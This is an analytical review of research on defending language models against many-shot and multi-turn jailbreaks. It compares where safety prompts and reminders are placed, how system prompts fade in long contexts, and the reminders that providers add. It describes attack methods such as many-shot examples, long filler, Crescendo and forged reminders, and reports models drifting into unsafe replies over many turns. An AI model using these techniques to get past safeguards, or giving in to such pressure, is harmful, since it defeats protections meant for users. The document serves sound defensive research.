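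The result can't be explained just by the model giving more weight to recent examples, the last of which is a refusal, either. Suppose each example counts half as much as the one after it. The final refusal then outweighs all the harmful examples together, however many there are. But without the refusal, the last five harmful examples would carry about 97% of the total weight, and an attacker would gain nothing from adding hundreds more. Anil and colleagues found large gains well beyond 64 shots. So either the model gives a late refusal extra weight beyond its recency, perhaps because of its safety training, or the second question diverts it from the first. The position test is good evidence that the end of the prompt is the best of the three places, but it tells us little about the reason.

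### From a refusal to a warning in words

Moving a warning to the end might help less than moving a refusal there, because a warning gives the model no pattern to copy. A warning also adds no second question, which removes one source of doubt about the result.

Chen and colleagues' study provides little evidence about warnings, because the only worded instruction they tested was Goal Prioritization and it is unclear what they ran under that name. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented the original method, in which the prompt tells the model to rank safety above helpfulness and includes two examples, a harmless question with its answer and a harmful question with a refusal. The model writes a short private analysis before its reply. Chen and colleagues instead describe generating five candidate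 replies and ranking them, and they cite a different paper, about training models to respect privileged instructions.

Their version lowered the many-shot success rate on Llama from 63.5% to only 52.0%. With the original method, Zhang and colleagues had cut the average success rate of 50 other jailbreak prompts on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%. The attacks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and the 52.0% shouldn't count against the original method until someone confirms that the many-shot test used it.

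Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, compared safety text in ordinary language placed before and after the user's request. Their program starts from a hand-written sentence and rewrites it repeatedly, keeping the versions that make the model most likely to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. They ran it from three starting sentences for each position. They then tested the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat against GCG, an attack that adds to the request a string of characters found by automated search.

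| Attack | Text before the request | Text after the request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, prepared without the defence | 13% (5–17%) | 6% (4–8%) |
| GCG, prepared against the defence | 57% (54–59%) | 15% (12–19%) |

The main figures are averages, and the ranges cover the three safety texts. Against the ordinary attack, the ranges for the two positions overlap, and the best text before the request did about as well as the texts after it. When the attacker prepared the attack string with the defence in place, every text after the request did far better than every text before it.

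This supports placing safety text written in words after the attack, with some reservations. The program optimised each text for its own position, so wording and position changed together. The prompts were short and contained no block of harmful examples. GCG also normally puts its string at the end of the request, and a sentence after the string may disrupt it in a way that would not happen in a many-shot attack.

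The best sentence the program found for Llama 2 contains no warning: "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." Placing it after the request cut the average success rate of six attacks from 51.5% to 3.8%. The few-shot attack of Wei and colleagues, the forerunner of many-shot jailbreaking, was one of the six, and its success rate fell from 69% to 0%. The program selected the sentence for its effect on this particular model, so an ordinary polite remark might do nothing. Still, the result makes it seem more important to test a neutral text in place of the warnings, a control that Anthropic left out.

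Studies of Self-Reminder do not fill this gap, because researchers use the name for different placements of the safety text. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) keeps the original form, with sentences before and after the request. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) puts all of the sentences before the request, including the one that begins with "Remember". Ma and colleagues used only a system prompt. A success rate for "Self-Reminder" therefore means little unless the reader knows where the text was placed.

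On this evidence, the 11-word line at the end of Anthropic's prompt probably did more than the 62-word paragraph at the start. A refusal and a reminder at the start both did little against many-shot attacks on a small Llama model, and twenty refusals at the start did little to protect Claude 2.0. If a defender has room for only one warning, the end is the better place for it. The opening paragraph may still have helped, for example by making the closing line easier to interpret.

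With reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, a provider can place a reminder even later. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) compares a written reminder in the prompt, in the reasoning and in the answer. The reminder worked best in the reasoning, even though the answer comes later, so a reminder may need to appear while the model is still working out how to respond. However, inserting it in the reasoning every time made the models considerably less useful.

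## Does an opening system prompt protect less as the context gets longer?

Chen and colleagues put a refusal at the start of the prompt, and it performed poorly. Harmful examples filled the space between the refusal and the request, so the result doesn't show whether distance alone weakens an opening instruction. Testing that requires filling the space with harmless text.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this in *Constitutional Adapters* by putting up to 65,536 tokens of an old history book between a system prompt and a fixed jailbreak. The benefit of the system prompt shrank as the gap grew, and eventually the model did worse with the prompt than without it. The result comes from one small model and one type of attack. The usual explanation, that models pay less attention to distant text, explains only part of this effect.

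### Comparing at equal length

The obvious test is to give a model a safety prompt, lengthen the context and count refusals. But length can change a model's refusals even when there is no safety prompt, so a fall may have nothing to do with the prompt. The right comparison is between the same model with and without the prompt, at the same length:

B(L) = D₁(L) − D₀(L)

L is the amount of filler. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail, or 100% minus the attack success rate. D₁ is the defence rate with the safety prompt, and D₀ is the rate without it. B is the benefit of the prompt in percentage points.

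Suppose a model with a safety prompt stops 90% of attacks in a short context and 60% in a long one. If the same model without the prompt stops 50% and 20%, the prompt adds 40 percentage points at both lengths. If the model without the prompt stops 50% at both lengths, the prompt's benefit falls from 40 points to 10 as the context gets longer.

The comparison also needs an attack that works fairly often without the system prompt. If a model already stops 98% of attacks, adding the prompt can raise that rate by at most two percentage points at any context length.

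### The padding experiment

Lowet and Kurzeja used Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Each prompted input contained the system prompt, then filler text from Basil Tozer's *The Horse in History* (1908), then the jailbreak. The unprompted inputs left out only the system prompt. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, a similar public collection. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, counted a reply as harmful only if it was specific and convincing.

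Lowet and Kurzeja compared two system prompts. One tells the model, in 64 words, to refuse harmful requests and help fully with legitimate ones. The other is a summary, about 7,700 tokens long, of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its models to have. They tried 20 versions of each type and found no large differences between versions, so the results probably aren't due to unlucky wording.

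Both prompts worked well without filler. The jailbreak succeeded 56.0% of the time with no system prompt, 35.5% with the short one and 12.8% with the long one. Three other fixed jailbreaks succeeded 24–35% of the time with no system prompt. The short prompt lowered those rates to 1–12% and the long one to 3–24%.

Length also affected the unprompted model:

| Filler before the jailbreak | Defence rate without a system prompt |
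|---|---|
| None | 44.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 52.5% |
| 16,384 tokens | 50.6% |
| 32,768 tokens | 45.9% |
| 65,536 tokens | 35.9% |

These percentages match whole numbers of failed attacks out of 259, the size of the pool of harmful requests. If that was the sample, the initial rise of 8 points could be chance, but the fall of 17 points between 8,192 and 65,536 tokens is too large to be chance (the 95% interval is roughly 8 to 25 points). Without the unprompted runs, a researcher would have attributed this fall to the system prompt.

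As filler lengthened the context, the defence rate fell faster with a system prompt than without one, and eventually dropped below the unprompted rate at the same length. Lowet and Kurzeja show the prompted rates only in a graph and don't state the length at which the two crossed. The unprompted model never stopped more than 52.5% of attacks at the tested lengths, so the prompted model must have stopped less than 52.5% where it did worse. Without filler, the model stopped 64.5% of attacks with the short prompt and 87.2% with the long one.

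The experiment covers only one of the four fixed jailbreaks. Lowet and Kurzeja left out the other three because their success changed a lot with context length even without the prompt, which would have made the differences hard to interpret. The reason is sensible, but the omission leaves open whether the prompt's benefit would fade against them too.

Lowet and Kurzeja repeat their main jailbreak, misalignment, over-refusal and capability tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. They write that the effects in these models were somewhat smaller and more variable but generally agreed with those in Qwen. They report the padding experiment only for Qwen, so it doesn't support a claim about all four model families.

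Qwen3.5-4B's design may affect the result. Three of every four layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of attending to each earlier token. An early instruction could fade from that summary more easily than it would in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, where every layer can attend to the whole context. Running the same experiment on Llama would help test this explanation.

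Defences that alter Qwen3.5-4B's internal computations at every token kept working in long contexts, so the model could still refuse there. The system prompt always came before the filler, so it was far from the jailbreak whenever the context was long, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of distance and length. Putting the same prompt after the filler would show whether it becomes effective again when it is close to the jailbreak, or whether this model follows all system prompts less well in long contexts.

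### Attention and the dilution sum

Lowet and Kurzeja designed the experiment around a hypothesis about attention. In ordinary attention, each earlier token j gets a score s_j for its relevance to the current step. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

The sum runs over all the tokens the model can attend to. Because the attention weights have a fixed total, every token added to the context takes some weight from the others. If all the scores are equal, a warning of m tokens beside n other tokens gets m/(m + n) of the weight. For a warning of 80 tokens, this share is 7.4% beside 1,000 other tokens and 0.11% beside 70,000.

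Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, argues that a system prompt must lose influence over the output as the context grows. The prompt has a fixed length, so its share of the context tends to zero, and Rivasseau concludes that its share of attention must fall as well. The paper contains no experiments, and the argument assumes that the model spreads its attention evenly across the context, which trained models do not do.

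Suppose instead that each token of the warning gets r times the weight of a filler token. The share of the warning is then m·r/(m·r + n):

| Weight of a warning token, relative to a filler token | Share beside 1,000 tokens | Share beside 70,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal attention) | 7.4% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 44% | 1.1% |
| 70 | 85% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 53% |

A factor of 70 fully makes up for the longer context. Because the weights are exponentials of the scores, this requires a lead of only about 4.2 in the score (the natural logarithm of 70). Each further doubling of the filler requires another 0.7. If the lead a model can give a warning has a maximum, a long enough context will still outweigh the warning, so Rivasseau is right about the limit. But a defender can't tell from the limit whether this happens at ten thousand tokens or ten billion.

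In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two language models talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, and measured how well the models followed their instructions. As the conversation went on, the models drifted from their instructions and their attention to the system prompt decayed strongly. The researchers also tested split-softmax, a method that increases attention to the system prompt at run time and needs no training. It gave a better trade-off between following instructions and general performance than two other methods.

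This is reasonable support for a link between attention and drift, but Li and colleagues present the causal claim as a hypothesis. Extra attention may strengthen an instruction even if the instruction had weakened for some other reason. They also studied conversations, in which the models' own replies accumulate as the context gets longer. Lowet and Kurzeja avoided this by using a single long input, but they tested the attention hypothesis through the model's answers and did not report measuring attention to the system prompt.

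### Why dilution cannot be the whole story

The dilution calculation doesn't account for position. If attention is equal, 80 tokens get 0.11% of the weight beside 70,000 others, whether they come first or last. But Chen and colleagues found that the same refusal worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the start. Models can also answer a 20-token user request that comes after the text of an entire book.

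Filler dilutes the jailbreak as well as the system prompt. In the padding experiment, both were short blocks of text in a long context, so filler reduced their weight in the same proportion. If the outcome depends on the balance between them, equal dilution would not change it. The system prompt must therefore have lost more weight than the jailbreak did, which suggests that its distance from the answer matters as well as its share of the text.

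One possible reason is that models cope poorly with very distant tokens because few of their training examples require them to connect text that far apart. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *When Refusals Fail* to explain why agents lose track of their tasks, but they did not test it.

Distance doesn't explain everything either. If the model ignored its system prompt completely, it should do about as well as a model without one. Lowet and Kurzeja found that it did worse. This could be chance, as they don't give the size of the deficit in numbers. If it isn't, the prompt still had an effect, in the wrong direction, and the wording of the short prompt may explain why. It ends with an instruction to "help fully, directly, and without hedging" with legitimate requests. If the model could no longer recognise the jailbreak as harmful but still followed this instruction, its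 harmful answers would be more complete. Nobody has tested this, though it would only require running the prompt without its last sentence.

Comparing the two system prompts could also test whether dilution is the main problem. If attention were spread equally across all tokens, a prompt of about 80 tokens would get 0.12% of the weight beside 65,536 tokens of filler, while one of 7,700 tokens would get 10.5%, nearly ninety times as much. If dilution were the main problem, the longer prompt, a summary of the constitution, should hold up much better in long contexts. In their text, Lowet and Kurzeja discuss the two prompts together and report no such advantage. If separate figures showed that both prompts faded at about the same rate, that would be strong evidence that the main problem is distance rather than dilution.

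### What length does without a safety prompt

The unprompted Qwen model was not unusual in changing its behaviour with length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tested six open models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The test used 50 harmful requests that models had refused in a short prompt, and each experiment ran five times with the examples in a different order. In one condition, the prompt opened with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, which didn't mention safety, and continued with harmful examples. The attack success rates were:

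| Model | About 32,000 tokens | About 64,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 10.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |

Two of the models resisted the attack almost completely until the last doubling, then became vulnerable. This sudden change doesn't look like the smooth power law that Anil and colleagues found, and it came near the models' maximum context length. It may have had a cause other than gradually learning a pattern, such as a general failure to handle very long inputs.

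Another experiment in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* supports this. It kept the context at about 128,000 tokens and varied the number of examples, using either a few long ones or many short ones. When the number rose from 128 to 2,048, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 80% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 92% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B. But on the other four models, the rate stayed below 15% at this length for any number of examples. The paper's conclusion that context length is the main factor therefore fits two of its six models much better than the rest.

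The zero success rates for Llama-3.1-8B also need careful interpretation, because many-shot attacks on the same model often succeeded in tests by Ma and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Those tests used different requests and examples, and selecting only requests that models already refused probably lowered the success rates here. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* also reports that the probability of harmful answers from this model rose steadily with more examples, even though the attacks' success rate stayed near zero.

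Some of the paper's experiments used harmless filler, which should isolate the effect of length, but their prompts opened with an instruction designed to switch off the model's safety behaviour, so they measure how well a hostile opening instruction works as the context grows. With ordinary essays as filler, the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 3% in a very short context to 91% in a longer one, then fell to 15% at 128,000 tokens. The later fall would be expected if opening instructions, whether protective or hostile, weaken as the context grows. But the initial rise doesn't fit that explanation. With meaningless dummy text, the rate at 128,000 tokens was 95%, so the type of filler mattered as much as its length.

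### Long contexts in agents

Hadeliya and colleagues studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a search engine or an email account. They took tasks from AgentHarm, a public test with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. They used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that most failures would be due to the padding. In the main results, the padding was random tokens placed after the task, so the harmful request was far from the point where the model began to act.

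| Model | Stated context window | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Very high throughout, with no fall up to 150,000 tokens |

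The range for Grok reflects an inconsistency in the paper. The abstract gives a rate of about 10%, while the results section gives half of the original 80%.

Refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety here, because some models also became less able to do the tasks. As GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose, its score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from about 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training set off many of its refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmless tasks was zero, and an agent that can't complete a harmless task is unlikely to complete a harmful one. A fall in refusals would be much more worrying in a model that stayed competent.

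The timing of an agent's refusal also matters, because an agent that searches for information and then declines to post the result counts as having refused even though it has done part of the job. Some refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, and long contexts raised the share of these late refusals, especially for Grok.

When Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding before the task, the performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok declined more slowly. Lowet and Kurzeja used a similar layout, with filler between the system prompt and the request. But Hadeliya and colleagues didn't compare models with and without a safety prompt in either layout, so their study can't show how much of any change in refusals was due to the system prompt. They also ran three of the models through an outside service, and filters there or at the model's provider may have affected the results.

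GPT-5, the strongest model in these experiments, is a counterexample to any general rule that models refuse less often as the context gets longer. It is weaker evidence about system prompts, because it refused so consistently that a safety prompt would have added little even in a short context. That left little benefit to lose as the context grew. Testing whether the benefit fades in a model like this would require an attack that often succeeds without the prompt and often fails with it.

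## Does protection fade over many turns, and does repeating the reminder restore it?

Results from padding a context may not carry over to live conversations, where the user reads each reply before deciding what to send next. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user press three open models for harmful help over about a hundred messages. The models' first replies were nearly all safe, but by the end most replies were unsafe.

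In one study, safety prompts at the start of the conversation barely helped against multi-turn attacks. In another, a reminder in every user message helped much more, but that defense also included a long system message, so it is unclear how much the repetition helped.

### Why turns are different from length

When a model complies with a harmful request, even partly, its answer stays in the context for every later reply. It then works much like a shot in a many-shot prompt, except that the model wrote it. Refusals also stay in the context and should make later refusals more likely, which is the idea behind In-Context Defense. Extra turns could therefore make a model either safer or less safe, depending on how it responds in the early ones.

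The user can also respond to a refusal by, for example, rewording the request or giving a reason for it. A multi-turn attack often starts with messages that nobody would refuse. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small Llama model to look for signs of manipulation before each reply. In multi-turn attacks it flagged 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while in harmless conversations it flagged almost none. By the time such an attack contains something to refuse, several exchanges separate the request from the opening warning.

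More turns also give the attacker more attempts, and this can make protection seem to fade when it hasn't changed. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being unsafe, whatever came before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation of T replies is then

1 − 0.95^T

which is 26% for 6 replies and 93% for 51. A study that counts a conversation as a success if any reply is harmful will report higher rates for longer conversations even if the model is equally safe at every turn. To find out whether protection fades, researchers have to measure the share of safe replies at each turn, as Salmani and Lewis did.

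### A hundred messages of pressure

Salmani and Lewis tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the request. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

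Depth measures a conversation's length by counting both speakers' messages after the opening request. The assistant's replies are at odd depths, so a conversation of depth 11 contains 6 replies and one of depth 101 contains 51.

| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
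| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for depth 11 and depth 101 come from separate experiments. In the depth-11 experiment, both speakers wrote two alternative messages at every step, which produced a tree of 2,048 conversations. Salmani and Lewis generated ten such trees for each model and request. In the depth-101 experiment, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

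The first-reply rates are less precise than the others because each tree contains only two first replies. Ten trees give 20, so 100% means 20 safe replies out of 20 (a 95% interval of about 84–100%). The paper gives identical first-reply rates for the long experiment, probably because Salmani and Lewis reused them. Even so, a fall from at least 84% to 44% or less is far too large to be chance.

Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe rate fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, then by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. If a provider waited until a conversation was long to add a reminder, most of the decline would already have happened, at least with a user who pushes from the start.

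Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. These generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe. This suggests that the replies depended on the conversation's history as well as the latest message. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because a short follow-up question can look harmless on its own and still ask for more of a harmful answer.

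Two requests are too few to show how common the decline is. All the labels come from one classifier, which might be more likely to label the same reply unsafe after a long hostile conversation, and that would exaggerate the decline. Human labels on a sample of late replies would be a good check. The simulated user and the assistant are also copies of the same small model and can get stuck repeating themselves, so an unsafe answer that the assistant repeats twenty times counts as twenty unsafe replies.

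The study also can't separate the effects of length, repetition and the model's earlier answers, because all three grow together. A useful comparison would be to send a hundred harmless messages and then make the harmful request for the first time. If the model refused as reliably as in a new conversation, length alone would not be the problem. Salmani and Lewis did not compare different safety prompts either, so the experiment shows a decline but not whether a prompt would slow it.

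### Fading, or failing to recover?

The safe rate could fall in much the same way even if the effect of safety training didn't fade over the conversation. This could happen if the risk of a first unsafe response were the same at every turn and a model seldom returned to safe responses after giving one.

Let a be the chance that an unsafe reply follows a safe one, and b the chance that a safe reply follows an unsafe one. If s(t) is the share of safe replies at reply t, then

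s(t + 1) = (1 − a) · s(t) + b · (1 − s(t))

and s(t) settles at b/(a + b). With a at 16% and b at 7%, a model that starts with only safe replies is safe 49% of the time at the sixth reply and 30% at the fifty-first. These are almost exactly the averages in Salmani and Lewis's results. The match is no evidence for the model, because the two values were chosen to fit two points, but it does show that nothing has to fade for the safe rate to fall.

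The two accounts lead to different predictions about late turns. With these values, the curve is nearly flat after about 20 replies. Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline near the end of their long conversations, which would suggest some real fading in addition to the slips. One could test this directly by looking only at conversations with no unsafe reply so far and checking whether the risk of a first one rises with each turn.

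The distinction matters for reminders, because a reminder could prevent slips, help the model recover from them, or both.

| What the reminder does | a | b | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 7% | 49% | 30% |
| Halves the risk of a slip | 8% | 7% | 70% | 47% |
| Doubles the chance of recovery | 16% | 14% | 56% | 47% |
| Both | 8% | 14% | 74% | 64% |

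Preventing slips and helping the model recover from them are equally useful in the long run, but prevention does more in the first few replies. An opening system prompt can help prevent slips. A repeated reminder is more likely to help the model recover, because it can come after the model has given in and prompt it to reconsider. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations report both the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery after partial compliance, which would supply the numbers for a table like this one.

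### Opening safety prompts against multi-turn attacks

Lowet and Kurzeja tested their two system prompts against Crescendo and ActorAttack, which approaches the harmful subject through people and things connected with it. The attacker was an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, modified so that it no longer refuses, and the target was the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. These are the attack success rates, calculated from the differences that they report:

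| System prompt | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Short safety prompt | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| Summary of Claude's constitution | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The short prompt lowered the success rate by 3.2 points for Crescendo and 4.9 for ActorAttack, compared with 20 to 24 points for the four fixed jailbreaks. The effect of the long prompt was too small to distinguish from chance.

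Part of the difference may come from the number of attempts rather than from the prompts losing their effect after a few turns. Crescendo had up to 20 queries for each harmful goal. If every query succeeded independently with the same probability, an overall success rate of 99.2% would require a probability of about 21% per query, and 96.0% would require 15%. A prompt that made each query nearly a third less likely to succeed would therefore lower the overall rate by only three points. This is a rough estimate, because each query builds on the conversation so far and so isn't independent. A single success rate for the whole conversation also can't show whether the prompt helped less at the tenth turn than at the second.

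A defender still cares about the final attack success rate, however it came about, and a rate of 96% means little protection. Some of the defences that changed Qwen's internal computations lowered both rates far more than the prompts did, so prevention was possible in principle.

Lowet and Kurzeja also ran an audit in which Claude Sonnet 5 played users and tools for up to fifteen turns, and Claude Opus 5 scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. The short safety prompt improved the score for help with cyber, biological and chemical harm by 0.4 points (margin of error 1.3). The improvement exceeded the margin of error for only one of the six behaviours, reinforcing users' delusions, and only slightly (1.6 points, margin 1.5). The audit used ten scenarios for each behaviour, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

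### A reminder in every message

Miah and colleagues used a multi-turn version of Self-Reminder as a baseline for their own defence. It adds a system message of about 200 words telling the model to consider the whole conversation, including whether the user is steering it gradually towards harmful content or repackaging a request the model has already refused. It also wraps every user message in the original Self-Reminder sentences, with 24 words before the message and 15 after it.

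They tested this version on Llama-3.1-8B with seven multi-turn attacks and 120 harmful requests. In most of the tests, the attacker was Qwen3-32B.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with Self-Reminder | Attacker's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 71.7% | 1.7 times |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 25.8% | 3.7 times |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 11.7% | 4.1 times |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 70.8% | 1.8 times |
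| ICON | 86.7% | 61.7% | 2.0 times |
| FITD | 80.8% | 40.8% | 2.9 times |
| AMA | 48.3% | 25.2% | 2.3 times |
| Average | 74.9% | 44.0% | |

This is a substantial improvement for a defence that needs no training, though the two strongest attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Some of the improvement probably came from the model refusing more requests in general, since its full compliance with harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects fell from 93.0% to 61.1%.

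The last column is the average effort per harmful request divided by the success rate, relative to the undefended model. For Crescendo, Miah and colleagues measure effort in turns. The success rate fell to about a third of the undefended rate, which alone would multiply the figure in the last column by 2.9, so the average number of turns must have risen by only about 30%. That average includes the runs that failed after using up their turns. The reminder thus seems to have worked mainly by making attacks fail, and to have delayed the successful ones only slightly, if at all.

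In Miah and colleagues' tests, Self-Reminder cut Crescendo's success rate by 48 points, while Lowet and Kurzeja's opening prompt cut it by 3. For ActorAttack, the reductions were 33 and 5 points. Repeating the reminder in every message may explain the gap. The number of attempts doesn't explain it, because Miah and colleagues gave Crescendo three tries of up to ten turns each. The target model alone probably doesn't explain it either, since Lowet and Kurzeja saw similar general trends on Llama-3.1-8B.

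But the studies used different attackers and judges, and the undefended success rates were much lower in Miah and colleagues' tests, so their attacks may have been easier to stop. The system messages also differed. Lowet and Kurzeja's short prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests and doesn't mention conversations, whereas Miah and colleagues' 200-word message describes how multi-turn attacks work. Miah and colleagues did not test the system message and the repeated sentences separately, so we can't tell how much the repetition contributed.

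Chen and colleagues varied the position of a refusal and found that it stopped Crescendo completely only when it came after the request. This offers some indirect support for putting safety reminders near the latest message, but it doesn't show that they must also appear in every earlier message.

### How often should a reminder appear?

Li and colleagues tested repetition more directly. They repeated the system prompt during the conversation so that the model always had a recent copy of its instructions. This was one of the two methods that did worse overall than split-softmax in their experiment. But these were ordinary instructions, and following an instruction when nobody objects is easier than refusing a user who keeps asking.

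Rivasseau proposes a more systematic version, Invasive Context Engineering, in which the operator inserts a short control text after every t tokens of context, including in the model's own written reasoning. If the opening system prompt has p tokens, the control text has c tokens and the whole context has l tokens, then safety text makes up a share of

p/l + c/t

of the context. The first term shrinks towards zero as the context grows, but the second doesn't depend on l, so the share never falls below c/t. An 80-token reminder every 4,000 tokens guarantees a share of 2%, and one every 800 tokens guarantees 10%.

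Rivasseau concludes that the operator can make the security guarantee as strong as desired by choosing a high enough share. The paper doesn't test the proposal, and the arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion, because it again assumes evenly spread attention and because even a fixed share of attention doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Regular reminders also keep the latest one close to the answer, an effect the formula leaves out. With a reminder every 800 tokens, that distance is never more than about 800 tokens. If distance matters more than the reminders' share of the context, as the position tests suggest, a single reminder at the very end would work as well as a hundred spread through the conversation, and would add far less text.

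Old reminders might even do harm. If a model gives an unsafe answer at the fourth turn despite a reminder, the context then contains an example of the reminder being ignored. The model may learn from that example to ignore later reminders, and twenty such examples would be strong evidence for doing so. A provider could avoid the problem by deleting each old reminder when it adds a new one, so that the context never contains more than one copy. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

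If a provider adds an 80-token reminder to each of 51 user messages, the conversation grows by about 4,000 tokens. Repeating Lowet and Kurzeja's 7,700-token summary of the constitution instead would add about 390,000.

Neither Miah and colleagues nor Lowet and Kurzeja varied how often the safety text appeared. An experiment to settle the question would keep the wording and attacks the same, compare a reminder at the start only, in every fifth message, in every message, and in the latest message only, and report the safe rate at each turn. If a reminder in the latest message only worked as well as one in every message, the benefit would come from the reminder's position rather than its repetition.

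### What companies add in long conversations

Safety can fail over many turns even without an attacker. Salmani and Lewis cite a lawsuit over the death by suicide of a teenager who had reportedly become attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot failed to redirect suicidal discussions and sometimes reinforced them. Such reports help explain why companies pay attention to long conversations themselves, though they don't establish what caused the death.

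Anthropic wrote in its published October 2025 system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". It said that a set of reminders might appear at the end of the user's message, between tags labelled as a long-conversation reminder, and told Claude to follow them where relevant and otherwise continue normally.

Rivasseau describes this as a test that ran between September and October 2025, but it seems to have lasted longer. Anthropic's public collection, *System Prompts*, includes a Claude Opus 4.7 prompt dated April 16, 2026, that still lists the long-conversation reminder, whose stated purpose is to help Claude remember its instructions. The reminder is one of six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send when a classifier reacts to the user's message or some other condition is met. The prompt doesn't specify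 how long a conversation must be before the reminder appears, or how often it repeats.

The reminder goes at the end of the latest user message, where the position tests suggest that safety text works best. Users can also forge a reminder there by typing text that imitates a message from Anthropic. To guard against this, the Opus 4.7 prompt states that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, and it tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text that encourages it to act against its values. This rule is sensible because Claude can follow it without identifying the sender. A forged reminder to be more cautious does little damage, and Claude should distrust any reminder to be less cautious, whoever wrote it.

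Some of Anthropic's opening instructions are also meant to make refusals last. Under the Opus 4.7 prompt, once Claude refuses a request for child safety reasons, it must treat all later requests in the same conversation with extreme caution. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a similar rule about copyright in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. After refusing to reproduce a text, Claude should keep refusing narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. These rules address the persistence that wore down the models in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, but because they are in the opening system prompt, they may also lose force as the conversation grows.

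It is unclear whether Anthropic still uses the long-conversation reminder with its newest models. Willison doesn't mention it in his account of the changes in Fable 5.1. He also concludes that important parts of the instructions remain unpublished, partly because Fable 5.1 described rules to him that aren't in the published prompt. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the published prompts as complete.

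OpenAI acknowledged the same general problem in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI therefore places the weakness in the training, whereas Anthropic's prompts refer to forgotten instructions. A reminder is a more obvious remedy for forgotten instructions than for weakened training, but Self-Reminder's results suggest that it can help a trained model refuse in either case.

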